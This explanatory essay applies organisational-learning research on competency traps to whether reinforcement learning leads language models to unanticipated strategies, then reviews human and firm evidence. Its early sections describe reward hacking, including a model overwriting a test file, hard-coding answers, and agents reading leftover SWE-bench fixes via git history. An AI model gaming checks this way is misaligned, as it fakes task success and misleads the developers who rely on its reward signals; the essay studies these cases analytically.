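# Competency traps and the chance that reinforcement learning finds unanticipated strategies

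## What is a competency trap, and what counts as an unanticipated strategy?

A competency trap occurs when a learner gets good results with an inferior method and so doesn't practise a better one enough to benefit from it. The idea comes from the study of organisations, where it helps explain why firms keep procedures they would be better off dropping. It also bears on whether an AI model that is already good at a task, when trained further for reward, will find a strategy nobody planned for or mostly get better at what it already does. A developer hoping for a new algorithm would like the model to find an unplanned strategy, while one worried that it will earn its reward without doing the task would often settle for improvement in what it already does.

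### The trap in organisations

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, described organisations as learning which procedures to use while also getting better at the ones they already use. In their example, a firm finds out which software systems suit it while its staff grow more skilled with the systems they already have. The results the firm sees therefore depend on both how good each system could be and how much practice the staff have had with it.

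In an invented example, a firm's accountants close the monthly books in two days with a program they have used for years. A new program would take them four days in the first month, but only one day after six months of practice. If the firm compares the programs after the first month, it will keep the old one, and the accountants will never get the practice they need with the new one. In Levitt and March's definition, good performance with an inferior procedure leads an organisation to build up experience with it, which leaves its experience with the superior procedure "inadequate to make it rewarding to use".

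Specialising is fine when the practised method also has the most potential. It becomes a trap when a neglected method has more potential, which is hard for the learner to spot because it has little evidence about that method. Levitt and March thought whole societies could get stuck this way, and gave the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine as examples.

Three years later March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, set out the two terms that most later work uses. Exploration, which covers search, variation, experiment and play, means trying methods whose worth is unknown. Exploitation, which covers refinement, efficiency and execution, means using and improving methods already known to work. The two compete for the same time and money. A learner that only explores spends time and money on experiments but never gets good enough at anything to profit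 from them, while one that only exploits is likely to settle into a stable routine that is worse than the best available. A competency trap is an example of this second problem, and March expects it because of how soon and how surely each kind of activity brings returns.

In computing, "exploitation" can also mean taking advantage of a flaw, which is confusing here because finding a flaw for the first time takes exploration in March's sense.

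### Training a model for reward

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing and code. Reinforcement learning comes later. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic loop. The model receives a prompt and generates an answer. A scorer gives the answer a number, called the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with good scores more likely and answers with bad scores less likely, and the loop repeats with the adjusted model. The scorer may be a second model, or an ordinary program that checks a sum or runs tests.

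Researchers call the model in this loop the policy, meaning the model viewed as a set of probabilities over what it will do in each situation. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. It may be a page of working for a maths problem, or an hour of reading files, running commands and editing code for a programming task. The starting model is the model before the reinforcement learning in question begins.

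Many of the experiments on language models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek-AI used to train its reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). GRPO samples a group of rollouts on the same prompt and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, relative to the spread of rewards in the group. Training then makes rollouts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

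In this loop, the policy has to produce a better answer itself, by sampling, before the reward can reinforce it. A behaviour that never appears in a rollout is never reinforced, however highly the scorer would have rated it. The results therefore depend heavily on the starting model. DeepSeek-AI attributes part of its success to the amount of mathematics and code in the model's earlier training, which let the model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select among and improve.

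However, all of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, so reward for one behaviour can raise the probability of a related one that the policy has never tried. For example, a model rewarded for checking its algebra may start checking its code. Reward still cannot act directly on the code-checking until it appears in a rollout.

Like the accountants, then, a policy learns how well a method works by using it. Whether training eliminates the methods the policy seldom uses depends on how the update affects them and how much variety the policy keeps during training.

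### Reward hacking and loopholes

Reward hacking is earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A loophole is a flaw in the reward or environment that makes this possible.

In a hypothetical task, a model has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The test file is in the same folder as the code, and a rollout earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. One rollout sorts the list and takes the middle value, or the average of the two middle values when the list has an even length, and earns 1. Another mishandles lists of even length and earns 0. A third leaves the function empty and replaces the test file with a single test that always passes, which also earns 1. This hack exploits a loophole, which is that rollouts can write to the test file.

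The update treats a reward of 1 the same way whether it came from an honest solution or a trick. Gui (2026) makes the general point in *Coding or Cheating?* that a reward captures only part of what the designer wants, so training strengthens a trick that earns the reward exactly as it strengthens an honest solution. This can happen without any intention to cheat, and the definition does not require one.

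To study the problem, researchers build environments much like the invented one. *SimHack* (2026) describes two, both made from medium and hard problems on LeetCode, a site for programming practice. In both, a program earns half a point for compiling and three more points if it passes either the full set of hidden tests or a weaker check. In one environment, the weaker check runs a test function that the model can write itself. In the other, the prompt asks for the most minimal code that passes the examples shown, and the weaker check runs only those examples, so a program that hard-codes a few answers can earn full reward.

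These two environments also illustrate a distinction from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising cases from machine learning. Sometimes the reward is flawed, as when it rewards matching a handful of examples, and sometimes the reward is reasonable but the environment is too loose, as when the program being tested can rewrite the test. People tend to leave constraints on the environment unstated because a human programmer wouldn't need to be told about them. Dharna and colleagues observe that an agent is bound only by the constraints somebody has implemented. They concede that the line between the two kinds of flaw is fuzzy, and for most purposes it matters little which kind a loophole is.

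Reward hacking can also be hard to see from the reward curve alone, because a rising reward can make the run look successful. DeepSeek-AI published a plot of one such run in which the reward rose while the model did worse on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site.

A competency trap harms a firm because the method it neglects is better by the firm's own standards. In reinforcement learning, "better" means earning more reward, and the method that earns the most may be a reward hack, which exploits a loophole. If a policy keeps succeeding with honest solutions and so never samples the hack often enough to adopt it, the policy is in a competency trap as measured by reward. Its developers would welcome that, but the same trap could also keep the policy from finding a brilliant honest solution, which they would want it to find.

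### What "unanticipated" can mean

When people say that a model found an unanticipated strategy, they may mean any of three things. The starting model may almost never have produced the strategy before training. The designers may not have thought of it when they built the task, or may have thought they had ruled it out. Or the strategy may be new to people altogether. Writers often conflate these meanings, but the cases show that a strategy can be unanticipated in one sense and not in another.

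In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied strategies that researchers already knew about but their model rarely produced. They trained a small language model on maths problems, with another language model judging its answers. Earlier work had shown that such judges sometimes mark absurd answers as correct, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues listed 14 families of these answers and found that 19 of the model's 174,760 responses before training belonged to any of them.

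A flaw in SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks taken from real bug reports in public software projects, shows the opposite pattern. Gui explains that the builder of this type of environment copies a project's repository (its code and the record of every change) and resets it to before the bug was fixed. The agent gets the bug report and earns the reward if its repair passes hidden tests. If the builder does not clean the copy properly, the record still contains the later change that fixed the bug, and the agent can look it up.

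Xiao, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*. They found that the official SWE-bench environments still contained later fixes that should have been deleted. In their experiment with Qwen3-32B, an open model, reinforcement learning in the uncleaned environments led to rollouts that earned reward by looking at those fixes. They tracked this behavior by counting phrases such as "git log --all", a command that lists a project's history across all its branches.

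The benchmark's maintainers had foreseen the danger and written code to hide that later history. They believed the code was enough, and were surprised when agents began to use the gap it left. The trick was probably easy for the model to find, though. Gui classes viewing the full history with this command as ordinary engineering practice, and counts it as honest work even when it happens to turn up later changes. Guides to the version-control program git and many public discussions of code mention the command, so a model that has read them will sometimes type it for good reasons. Xiao and colleagues do not report how often Qwen3-32B did so before training, so the trick's being easy to find is an inference, but a rate anywhere near as low as 19 in 174,760 would be strange.

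Strategies new to people are a much smaller class. The standard example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver of DeepMind recalls that players learn to make a move called the shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and human players have since accepted it. An unanticipated strategy therefore need not be a reward hack, since DeepMind had built AlphaGo to find strong moves and this one exploited no loophole. Developers can also anticipate a reward hack if they know about a loophole and leave it open.

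### Why the meaning changes the odds

If a strategy is rare for the starting model, we can estimate how often it will appear during training. Each training step in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues used 256 rollouts, and a run lasted 300 steps, which makes 76,800 rollouts. A behaviour that appears in one rollout in a hundred would come up two or three times in every step, giving the reward many instances to reinforce. A hack that appears in 19 of 174,760 rollouts should come up about eight times in a run. One run, with a policy that had not been pushed towards the hack beforehand, contained five instances, and the hack did not become common. If a behaviour had a one in a billion chance of appearing in each rollout, a developer would have to repeat the run about 13,000 times to expect a single instance.

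The policy's behavior changes during training, which these figures don't account for. Training can bring a remote strategy within reach by rewarding smaller changes that lead towards it. Silver describes AlphaGo's learning as millions of small discoveries, each building on earlier ones. This is probably the main way to reach strategies that are new to people, because a model that has learned from human writing will rarely produce one in a single step. It works only if the intermediate steps earn some reward themselves, so it doesn't help with a strategy that is rewarded only when complete.

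No comparable calculation exists for strategies that the designers failed to foresee. If two teams run identical training in identical environments, each with the same leftover fix in the repository, their policies have the same chance of finding it, but only a team that doesn't know about the fix can be surprised. A long list of surprises may therefore reflect hasty checking as much as wide search by the models, and it is little help in estimating how likely a policy is to reach a strategy it almost never samples.

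A competency trap can make a model's policy less likely to try anything other than its usual method, which makes rare strategies even rarer. It offers no protection when the usual method itself uses a loophole. For example, a model that habitually reads a project's history before fixing a bug can find a fix left there without exploring.

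## How does skill at one method keep a learner from a better one?

The accountants who kept their old program after a month's trial were right that it was faster that month. But they wrongly treated the month's results as a measure of how good each program could be. You can't tell from a single result how much of it comes from practice and how much from the method's potential, meaning what the method yields once mastered.

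Practice can matter a great deal. Levitt and March report a regularity that researchers found in aircraft factories in the 1930s and again during the Second World War. If $C_1$ is the direct labour cost of the first airframe a factory builds and $a$ is a constant, the cost of the $n$th is roughly

$$C_n = C_1 n^{-a}$$

If $a$ is 0.3, the labour cost per airframe falls by about 19% each time the total number built doubles, and the thousandth airframe costs about an eighth as much as the first. If a new design has half the labour cost of the old one at the same stage, its first airframe will still cost about four times as much as the old design's thousandth. The factory will have to build about a hundred of the new design to bring the cost down to the same level.

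### A worked example

In a simpler case, an old method yields 9 every time. A new one yields 6 on the first trial, then 8, 10, 12 and 14, and 15 from the sixth trial on.

| Trial | Old method | New method | Total gain or loss from switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | −4 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | −3 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 14 | +5 |
| 6 | 9 | 15 | +11 |

A learner that stops after one trial of the new method has got 6 from it, compared with 9 from the old one, so it goes back to the old method and never switches. A learner that persists is 4 behind in total after two trials, level after four and ahead from the fifth. After that, its lead grows by 6 with every trial.

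Whether a learner keeps the better method also depends on how it measures performance. By the third trial the new method yields 10 and the old one 9, but the new method's average so far is only 8. A learner that compares averages could drop the new method just after it has overtaken the old one. After four trials the averages are equal at 9, although the new method's latest result is 12.

The old method is sometimes the right choice. If only three tasks remain, switching loses 3 in total, no matter how good the new method would eventually have become.

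### What worsens or eases the trap

Levitt and March name two things that affect how likely a learner is to get stuck. One is the gap in potential between the methods. They think a learner is unlikely to stay with its current method if the alternative is much better. In the example, if every result of the new method were 4 higher, the first trial would yield 10, and even a learner that stops after one trial would switch. But the learner has to see the gap early or have some other reason to expect it. Raising only the new method's final yield from 15 to 30 would not change the choice of a learner that gave up after a first result of 6.

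The other is the speed of learning, which can worsen or ease the trap depending on what is being learned. Levitt and March take this point from *Learning from Experience in Organizations* (Herriott, Levinthal and March, 1985). Settling quickly on whichever method has done best so far makes the trap worse. A slower learner that gave the new method three trials before choosing would lose 3 by doing so, but would see it overtake the old one. Improving quickly at the new method eases the trap. If the new method yielded 6, 10, 14 and then 15, a learner that switched would never be more than 3 behind and would be ahead by the third trial.

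Getting better at the old method can also keep a learner from switching. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, describe refining an existing technology as a substitute for recognising a better one, because improvement in one place relieves the pressure to improve elsewhere. Suppose each use of the old method also raised its yield by 1, from 9 up to a limit of 14. The new method would still be better in the end, but making up the early losses would take ten trials instead of four.

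Levitt and March expect the most harm where newer methods tend to be better than older ones, as in a developing technology, because a learner there always has most of its practice with the version it ought to leave. They also point out that small accidents can have lasting results. If the learner in the example had happened to start with the new method, it would soon have been earning 15 and would have had no reason to try the old one. An observer who assumes that the learner must have picked the more efficient method will therefore sometimes be wrong, because the outcome can depend on which method it practised first.

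### The hot stove effect

In the example, the new method always starts at 6 and improves on schedule. Real results vary, so a good method can do badly at first. Denrell and March (2001) studied the consequences in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They called them the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

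When a learner overestimates a method, it keeps using the method, and the disappointing results correct the estimate. But it avoids methods it underestimates, so it collects no more results that could correct those estimates. Over time, its remaining errors are therefore mostly underestimates.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that sampling a method less after a bad start is enough to bias the learner's beliefs about it, even if the learner doesn't give up on it entirely. In his example, the payoffs have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or only one more if it is negative. It then averages all its samples.

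That final average is −0.141 in expectation, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average. Suppose one learner starts with an average of +1 and another with −1. In expectation, ten further results dilute the first learner's average to about 0.17, while one further result dilutes the second's only to about −0.67. Both learners weigh every result equally, but the unlucky one stops collecting results sooner. If learners took no further samples after a bad start, the expected average would be −0.235 by Denrell's formula.

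Denrell proved that the same bias arises for any distribution of payoffs, as long as better first results lead to larger samples. The bias grows with the spread of the payoffs and fades as samples accumulate, so it still affects a learner that has to choose early.

A more careful learner could allow for how little it has seen. Denrell considered Bayesian learners, which start with correct beliefs about how the quality of methods varies and update them by the rules of probability. If these learners sample a method more after good results, and payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, more than half of them end up with estimates below the average they started from. Their estimates are still right on average, because the minority that end up above the starting average are far enough above it to balance the rest.

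Denrell and March used the hot stove effect to reinterpret behaviour that people usually put down to character or culture. An organisation can look afraid of risk or hostile to change simply because it repeats what has worked. The effect biases learners against risky methods, whose early results are more likely to mislead, and against new methods, which every learner does badly at first for lack of practice. Fujikawa notes in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* that earlier studies disagreed about how strong the effect is in people.

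A learner can also underrate a method that rarely pays off, even if it never cuts its sampling short. Levinthal and March observe that experience seldom includes a rare event, and they expect most people who work on scientific discovery to underestimate their chances of a major discovery. If a method has a 1% chance of a very large payoff on each trial, about 82% of learners that try it twenty times will never see the payoff. Most learners will therefore reasonably conclude that the method is poor, and only the remaining 18% or so will have evidence of what it can do.

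According to Denrell and March, slower learning, less precise learning and less reliable memory of past results all reduce the bias. Each makes the learner more likely to go back to a method it has underrated, but also makes it persist longer with methods that really are bad.

### Why foresight is not enough

The older explanation of the competency trap was short-sightedness. Levinthal and March argued that learning favours the short run, methods close to those the learner already uses, and the lessons of success over those of failure. Managers who frequently change jobs, for example, have little reason to wait for the slower returns of exploration. On this view, a more patient learner that explored more would escape the trap.

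However, impatience alone would explain the worked example only if it were extreme. Suppose the learner knows the new method's whole schedule and expects the work to go on indefinitely. The old method is then the better choice only if the learner values each result at less than about 63% of the one before. If each trial takes a month, such a learner would value a result a year away at under half a percent of the same result today. Few learners are that impatient, but they usually don't know the schedule.

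Denrell and Le Mens (2020), in *Revisiting the competency trap*, modeled a rational learner with foresight who follows the optimal strategy for balancing exploration and exploitation. The learner chooses between alternatives with the same expected value, some with high initial rewards that fall with practice and others with low initial rewards that rise. Even this learner comes to prefer the first kind. Denrell and Le Mens attribute this bias to asymmetric error correction, the mechanism behind the hot stove effect.

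Reversing the order of the new method's first six results roughly illustrates the asymmetry. The reversed method yields 15, 14, 12, 10, 8 and 6, for the same total of 65. A learner that goes by its latest result will use it for five trials, because the fifth result is the first below 9, and by then it has seen all but one of the six. With the original order, the same learner leaves after one trial. It therefore corrects its mistakes about a method that starts well by continuing to use it, but keeps its mistake about one that starts badly because it stops too soon to see the later results.

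A far-sighted learner would not give up on a new method so readily, but it must still decide which methods are worth the early losses. Suppose that some methods starting at 6 are late bloomers, which improve as in the table, and the rest are duds, which always yield 6. The learner can tell which kind it has after the second trial. Over ten tasks, a late bloomer yields 35 more than the old method would, while a dud yields 6 less before the learner drops it. Trying such a method is therefore worthwhile if the chance that it is a late bloomer is above about 15%.

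A learner that believes a new method has only a 10% chance of being better than its current one will sensibly never try one, so it won't find out if the true chance is 50%. The opposite mistake is much easier to correct. A learner that believes the chance is 50% when it is really 10% will try new methods, find that most are no better, and lower its estimate. Both learners plan ahead and act correctly on what they believe.

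Zhu and Zhao, in *A Rational Model of Growth Mindset Theory*, found this pattern in simulations of agents that don't know how readily practice will improve their skills. At each of 45 steps, an agent either practises a skill, which earns nothing at that step but may raise the skill's level, or uses a skill to earn a reward based on its current level. In one setting, an easy skill yields a reward of 68 at first and 5 more for each level gained, while a hard skill yields 34 at first and 10 more per level.

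An agent that believes practice succeeds 30% of the time uses the easy skill from the first step and never practises. This choice makes sense given its belief, because by Zhu and Zhao's formulas it expects to earn 3,060 this way, compared with 2,380 from the best plan for the hard skill. If practice actually succeeds 70% of the time, the best plan for the hard skill would earn about 4,350 on average, but the agent gets no evidence about whether practice works because it never practises.

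When the true rate was 50%, and optimists and pessimists started equally far from it, only the optimists corrected their beliefs by much. But where practice seldom worked, the optimists earned less than the pessimists, who had been right to choose the easier option.

Denrell and Le Mens show that a learner may follow the best available strategy and still get stuck with an inferior method, because finding every method that starts badly but improves later would take too many trials on methods that never improve. Denrell describes this result as a rational "competency trap". The older account attributed the trap to bad planning. More patience will help a learner that undervalues the future, but one that already plans well needs evidence about methods it isn't using.

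That evidence could come from a side trial that doesn't interrupt the main work. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, a 2024 theoretical paper, proves that an agent able to explore one project while profiting from another will use the best project in the long run. In the standard set-up, where the agent learns only about the project it is using, it may never do so. The accountants could have one colleague close a copy of the books in the new program each month while everyone else used the old one. The colleague's results would show how much practice helps, though the others would still have to learn the program themselves.

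### Targets and the decision to search

A learner satisfied with its current method may never try a new one. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and March made targets central to their account of when firms look for alternatives. A target, or aspiration level, is the result that a learner counts as success. The usual assumption, as March summarises it, is that a learner searches less when its best known method does somewhat better than the target, and more when it does worse.

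The learner in the worked example counts 9 as a success if its target is 8, so it has no reason to look further. If its target is 10, it counts 9 as a failure and starts to search. The size of the possible improvement doesn't affect whether it searches, since it doesn't yet know what the new method could yield. Levitt and March add that organisations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either, so a learner with a target of 8 may treat 9 and 15 as much the same.

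Targets also change over time. Levitt and March say the most common assumption is that they depend on past results, for example through a moving average. If a learner has earned 9 for long enough, its target settles at 9 and it becomes content with that result. A learner can also base its target on others' results. If a firm hears that competitors earn 15 and adopts that as its target, it will see its own 9 as a failure.

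When the learner tries the new method, the speed at which its target adjusts affects whether a result counts as a success. Suppose the target starts at 9 and moves halfway towards each new result. The first trial yields 6, which is a failure, and the target drops to 7.5. The second yields 8, which is a success. If the target moves only a tenth of the way each time, it is still 8.7 at the second trial, so the learner fails twice before the third trial yields 10.

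Fast adjustment also has a drawback. Levitt and March point out that when a target follows results very closely, success or failure is almost a matter of chance. If the target hardly moves, an organisation can succeed or fail for long periods whatever it does, and during a long run of success it credits whichever methods it happens to be using.

The link between failure and search also has limits. Levinthal and March review studies in which people took more risks as they fell further below their targets, but became very cautious when their survival was in question. Risk-taking also rose slowly as people succeeded well beyond their targets. People who were only modestly successful were cautious, so a learner whose old method is slightly better than it needs to be may be reluctant to try others.

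### The opposite failure

Too much failure can also hold a learner back, by keeping it from settling on anything. In what Levinthal and March call the failure trap, an organisation tries something new, fails, replaces it with something else new, and fails again. They give three reasons why this can continue. Most new ideas are bad. Even good ones usually perform poorly until the organisation has practised them. And aspirations fall more slowly than they rise and remain biased towards optimism, so the results keep looking like failures.

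Suppose a learner with a fixed target of 10 meets a series of new methods, each as good as the new method in the table. It tries each one once, gets 6, and moves on. After ten tasks it has earned 60. It would have earned 90 by staying with the old method and 125 by persisting with any one new method. This learner has explored far more than a learner that never leaves the old method, but it has gained no useful practice with a better method.

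Levinthal and March think exploitation drives out exploration in organisations more often than the reverse. They suggest that a rapid rise in aspirations can break the competency trap, or false feedback that makes exploration look more valuable than it is. The failure trap ends when the organisation comes across an exceptionally good alternative or lowers its aspirations fairly quickly.

Raising the target is therefore a risky way to fix a competency trap. A target of 10 would make the learner in the worked example leave a method that yields 9. To benefit, the learner would have to keep using the new method through yields of 6 and 8, both worse failures against that target than the 9 it gave up.

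## What is the evidence for competency traps in people and firms?

The argument so far has relied on invented numbers. To identify a competency trap among real learners, a researcher has to know that a better method was available and that success with the old one kept the learner from adopting it. A laboratory experiment can establish both, because the experimenter builds the better method into the task, but the task is usually small. Studies of firms cover more important decisions, but it is much harder to establish what would have happened otherwise.

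### Good answers that hide better ones

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure out amounts of water using jugs of different sizes. The same method solved each of the first five problems. It also solved the next two, but so did a shorter method, which over 80% of the volunteers missed. Luchins then gave them a problem that only the shorter method could solve, and 64% failed it. In a comparison group that had skipped the first five problems, only 5% failed. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

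*Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) points out that five puzzles don't make anyone an expert, so it studied chess players, whose skill is measured precisely by official ratings. The test position allowed a five-move checkmate that every good player knows, called a smothered mate, and a less familiar checkmate in three. The researchers asked 34 strong players to find the shortest win, with no time limit. Anyone who missed it then saw a nearly identical position in which one piece had been moved to rule out the smothered mate. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this second position.

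| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the three-move mate with the familiar mate available | Found it with the familiar mate removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
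| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

Every expert who missed the shorter mate found it once the familiar one was removed, so they knew enough to find it. By success rate, the familiar solution brought the experts down to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker, to whom they would almost never lose a game. The groups were small, and because the two success rates compared at the bottom of the table are both 0%, they show only that the drop was at least that large. But a second experiment, with 36 other experts and four somewhat easier positions, gave similar results. The three expert groups succeeded 92%, 69% and 35% of the time with the familiar solution present, compared with 91%, 66% and 47% for the weaker players without it.

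The experts all said they kept looking for a shorter solution after finding the first, though typically for only about ten seconds. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same three researchers tracked players' eyes and found that the players kept looking at parts of the board that mattered for the familiar solution while reporting that they were searching for another.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found the same gaze pattern in a separate sample of 17 experts and 17 novices. In one position the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In three other positions the familiar move was a blunder, and no expert chose it. The familiar answer seems to block a better one mainly when it is good enough to accept, which fits the idea of an aspiration level.

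More skill did not make the problem worse among these experts. In the second experiment, stronger players more often saw the best move immediately. On three of the four positions, the international masters and grandmasters who didn't see it immediately later found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 32 for candidate masters. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the strongest players also know the less familiar patterns well, so these come to mind within the few seconds spent checking. Results outside chess are mixed. One study found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted glass, but a more carefully controlled replication found that experience with liquids helped.

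These experiments separate failing to notice a shorter solution from lacking practice at it, because the players could already carry out both solutions.

### Learners who never see what they missed

A different obstacle is that people often see the results only of the options they choose. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, in which 456 participants played beekeepers deciding whether to approach cartoon bees. Approaching a safe bee earned one point, approaching a dangerous one lost three, and avoiding a bee earned nothing. A bee was dangerous only if it had two particular features, such as a dotted body and two legs.

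A participant who avoids every dotted bee never loses a point. But in a round of 16 bees, four are dangerous and four others are dotted but safe, so the one-feature rule earns 8 points while the full rule earns 12. The participant can discover the missing 4 points only by approaching a dotted bee.

Some participants learned whether a bee was safe or dangerous after every decision, and others only when they approached it. By the final test, 5.3% of the first group were using a one-feature rule, compared with 21.3% of the second. When the early bees were ordered so that a single feature seemed to separate safe ones from dangerous ones, these figures rose to 8% and 42.7%. Among participants who got feedback only on the bees they approached, those who mostly used a one-feature rule finished with about 98 points and those who mostly used the full rule with 123, including the 50 that everyone started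 with.

This resembles the hot stove effect, except that people misjudge a whole category of options at once. The trap was also easier to cause than to prevent. When Liu and colleagues showed participants every kind of safe bee before any dangerous one, 28.9% still ended up with a one-feature rule. A replication with abstract shapes confirmed that a misleading start makes the trap more common, and this time the helpful order did reduce it somewhat. The size of the losses may also matter. In an earlier experiment they cite, the payoffs were reversed so that mistakes lost one point and the rare category earned three, and far fewer people got stuck.

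### Two days without the Underground

Commuters have more at stake than the chess players or the beekeepers did, and they repeat the same choice hundreds of times a year. In February 2014 a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, forcing many people to find another way to work. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (2015), Larcom, Rauch and Willems used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular morning commuters before, during and after the strike. If everyone had already been using their best route, they should all have gone back to it when the stations reopened.

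Among commuters who had never varied their journey before the strike, those who changed it during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely than those who hadn't to be using a different journey at the end of the following week. The comparison group is needed because some people change their route in any week.

The estimate depends on who counts as having been forced to experiment. The 5.4-point estimate comes from comparing people by what they did during the strike, but some may have changed their journey for other reasons. Comparing people by whether their usual station was due to close avoids most of that problem and gives 2.6 points. That figure is probably too low, because anyone whose connecting station closed is treated as unaffected. Definitions based on unusual journey times give 1.2 to 2.8 points.

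Commuters who had to experiment also ended up with journeys about 20 seconds shorter on average, out of roughly 32 minutes. That average includes everyone who went back to their old route. If the one in twenty who switched accounted for all of the gain, they saved six or seven minutes a trip.

Poor information seems to partly explain the effect. The Underground map distorts distances, and the effect tended to be stronger for people living where the distortion is greatest. By one measure, commuters on slow lines were also more likely to switch.

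To judge whether the commuters were right not to experiment earlier, Larcom and colleagues valued the time saved over four years at about £380 per person, an average that includes the people who found nothing better. On their reckoning, staying put was sensible only if trying a new route for a day would have cost more than £380 in trouble and delay, which is hard to believe. But the records end about a week after the strike, so the four years are an assumption. The reasoning also works only if commuters knew what experimenting was worth on average. Someone who is confident that their route is already the fastest has no reason to try another, like the pessimistic agents in Zhu and Zhao's simulations who never practised. Larcom and colleagues allow for this possibility, and in the version published in 2017 they write more cautiously that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour.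 The commuters may therefore have acted sensibly on mistaken beliefs about other routes.

### Successful firms after their industry changes

*The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) tested whether firms fall into competency traps despite having analysts and competitors to learn from. It studied two American industries that the government deregulated, airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980. Airlines that had competed on extra flights and service could now set their own fares and build networks around hub airports. The sample was 25 airlines and 125 trucking companies. For each company, the researchers measured profitability relative to its industry over the five years before deregulation, and how little seven indicators of its strategy varied over the five years after.

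More successful firms changed less after deregulation. An airline that had been one standard deviation more profitable than another before deregulation was 0.83 standard deviations more persistent afterwards, controlling for size, range of business and a change of chief executive. In trucking, the difference was 0.24 standard deviations. The more persistent firms also had larger declines in profitability, by 0.82 standard deviations in airlines and 0.13 in trucking, although the trucking result was only marginally significant.

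The second finding in particular is open to doubt. The persistent firms had done unusually well, and such firms tend to slip back towards the average whatever they do. The analysis of the decline did not control for past profitability, so some of the decline probably has nothing to do with persistence. The measure of persistence is also imperfect, since a firm that immediately changed its strategy and then stuck to the new one would count as persistent.

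Audia and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 168 students each managed a simulated mobile-phone company. At the start, some students received detailed advice that made them more successful. After eight rounds, the simulated government opened up the market and growth slowed, so heavy spending on advertising and sales staff no longer paid off. The students who had been more successful kept increasing that spending more than the others did (a standardised effect of 0.40), and the more students persisted, the further their profits fell.

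Random assignment rules out temperament as the reason the successful students persisted with their strategy. But the successful groups had also received more advice about which strategies would work, so they may have persisted partly because they trusted the advice. The successful students set themselves higher targets, and students with higher targets held on to the old strategy more, even though a target above current results is supposed to prompt a search for something new. These students seem to have expected the same methods to produce better results.

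Programmes that have firms document, standardise and steadily improve the way they work can, like success, make them concentrate on what they know. *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (Benner and Tushman, 2002) compared patents with certifications under one such programme, ISO 9000, in the photography and paint industries from 1980 to 1999. Photography firms with more certifications produced significantly fewer patents based entirely on knowledge new to the firm, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Patents that drew moderately on existing knowledge also declined, while those based on it for 80% or more increased. The pattern in paint was similar but weaker.

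A follow-up study of photography, *Dynamic or static capabilities?*, found that these programmes also weakened firms' response to digital technology, measured by new products instead of patents. Both studies fit March's claim that exploitation crowds out exploration. But firms choose when to seek certification, and a firm that has decided to cut costs may both standardise its work and stop funding unusual research. Patent counts also don't show whether the patents that firms didn't file would have been valuable. Paint makers were mostly trying to reduce costs and solvents, so staying close to what they knew may have suited them.

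### Polaroid, the keyboard and hindsight

Benner and Tushman wondered whether expertise in film had slowed Polaroid's response to digital photography. Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti had studied the company in *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (2000). Polaroid began work on digital imaging in the early 1980s and had a prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by 1992, but did not bring one to market until 1996. Its senior managers believed that profits came from film, much as a razor company makes its money on blades, and a digital camera used no film. Research spending was not enough to get Polaroid out of the trap, because the company had years of practice with the new technology but none at making a profit from it without film.

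Histories like this are persuasive, but they start from a known failure. Suppose 100 established firms each face a new technology with a one in five chance of replacing their own, and all of them stay with what they know. About twenty will get into trouble, and people will write histories of those firms, each describing a skilled firm that kept its old technology. These histories can't show whether staying was a bad bet at the time, because they leave out the eighty firms for which staying turned out well and any other firms that switched too early and failed. Audia and colleagues avoided much of this problem by including both successful and unsuccessful firms, but they used only airlines that operated throughout the ten years and truckers with at least nine years of data, which excluded firms that collapsed soon after deregulation.

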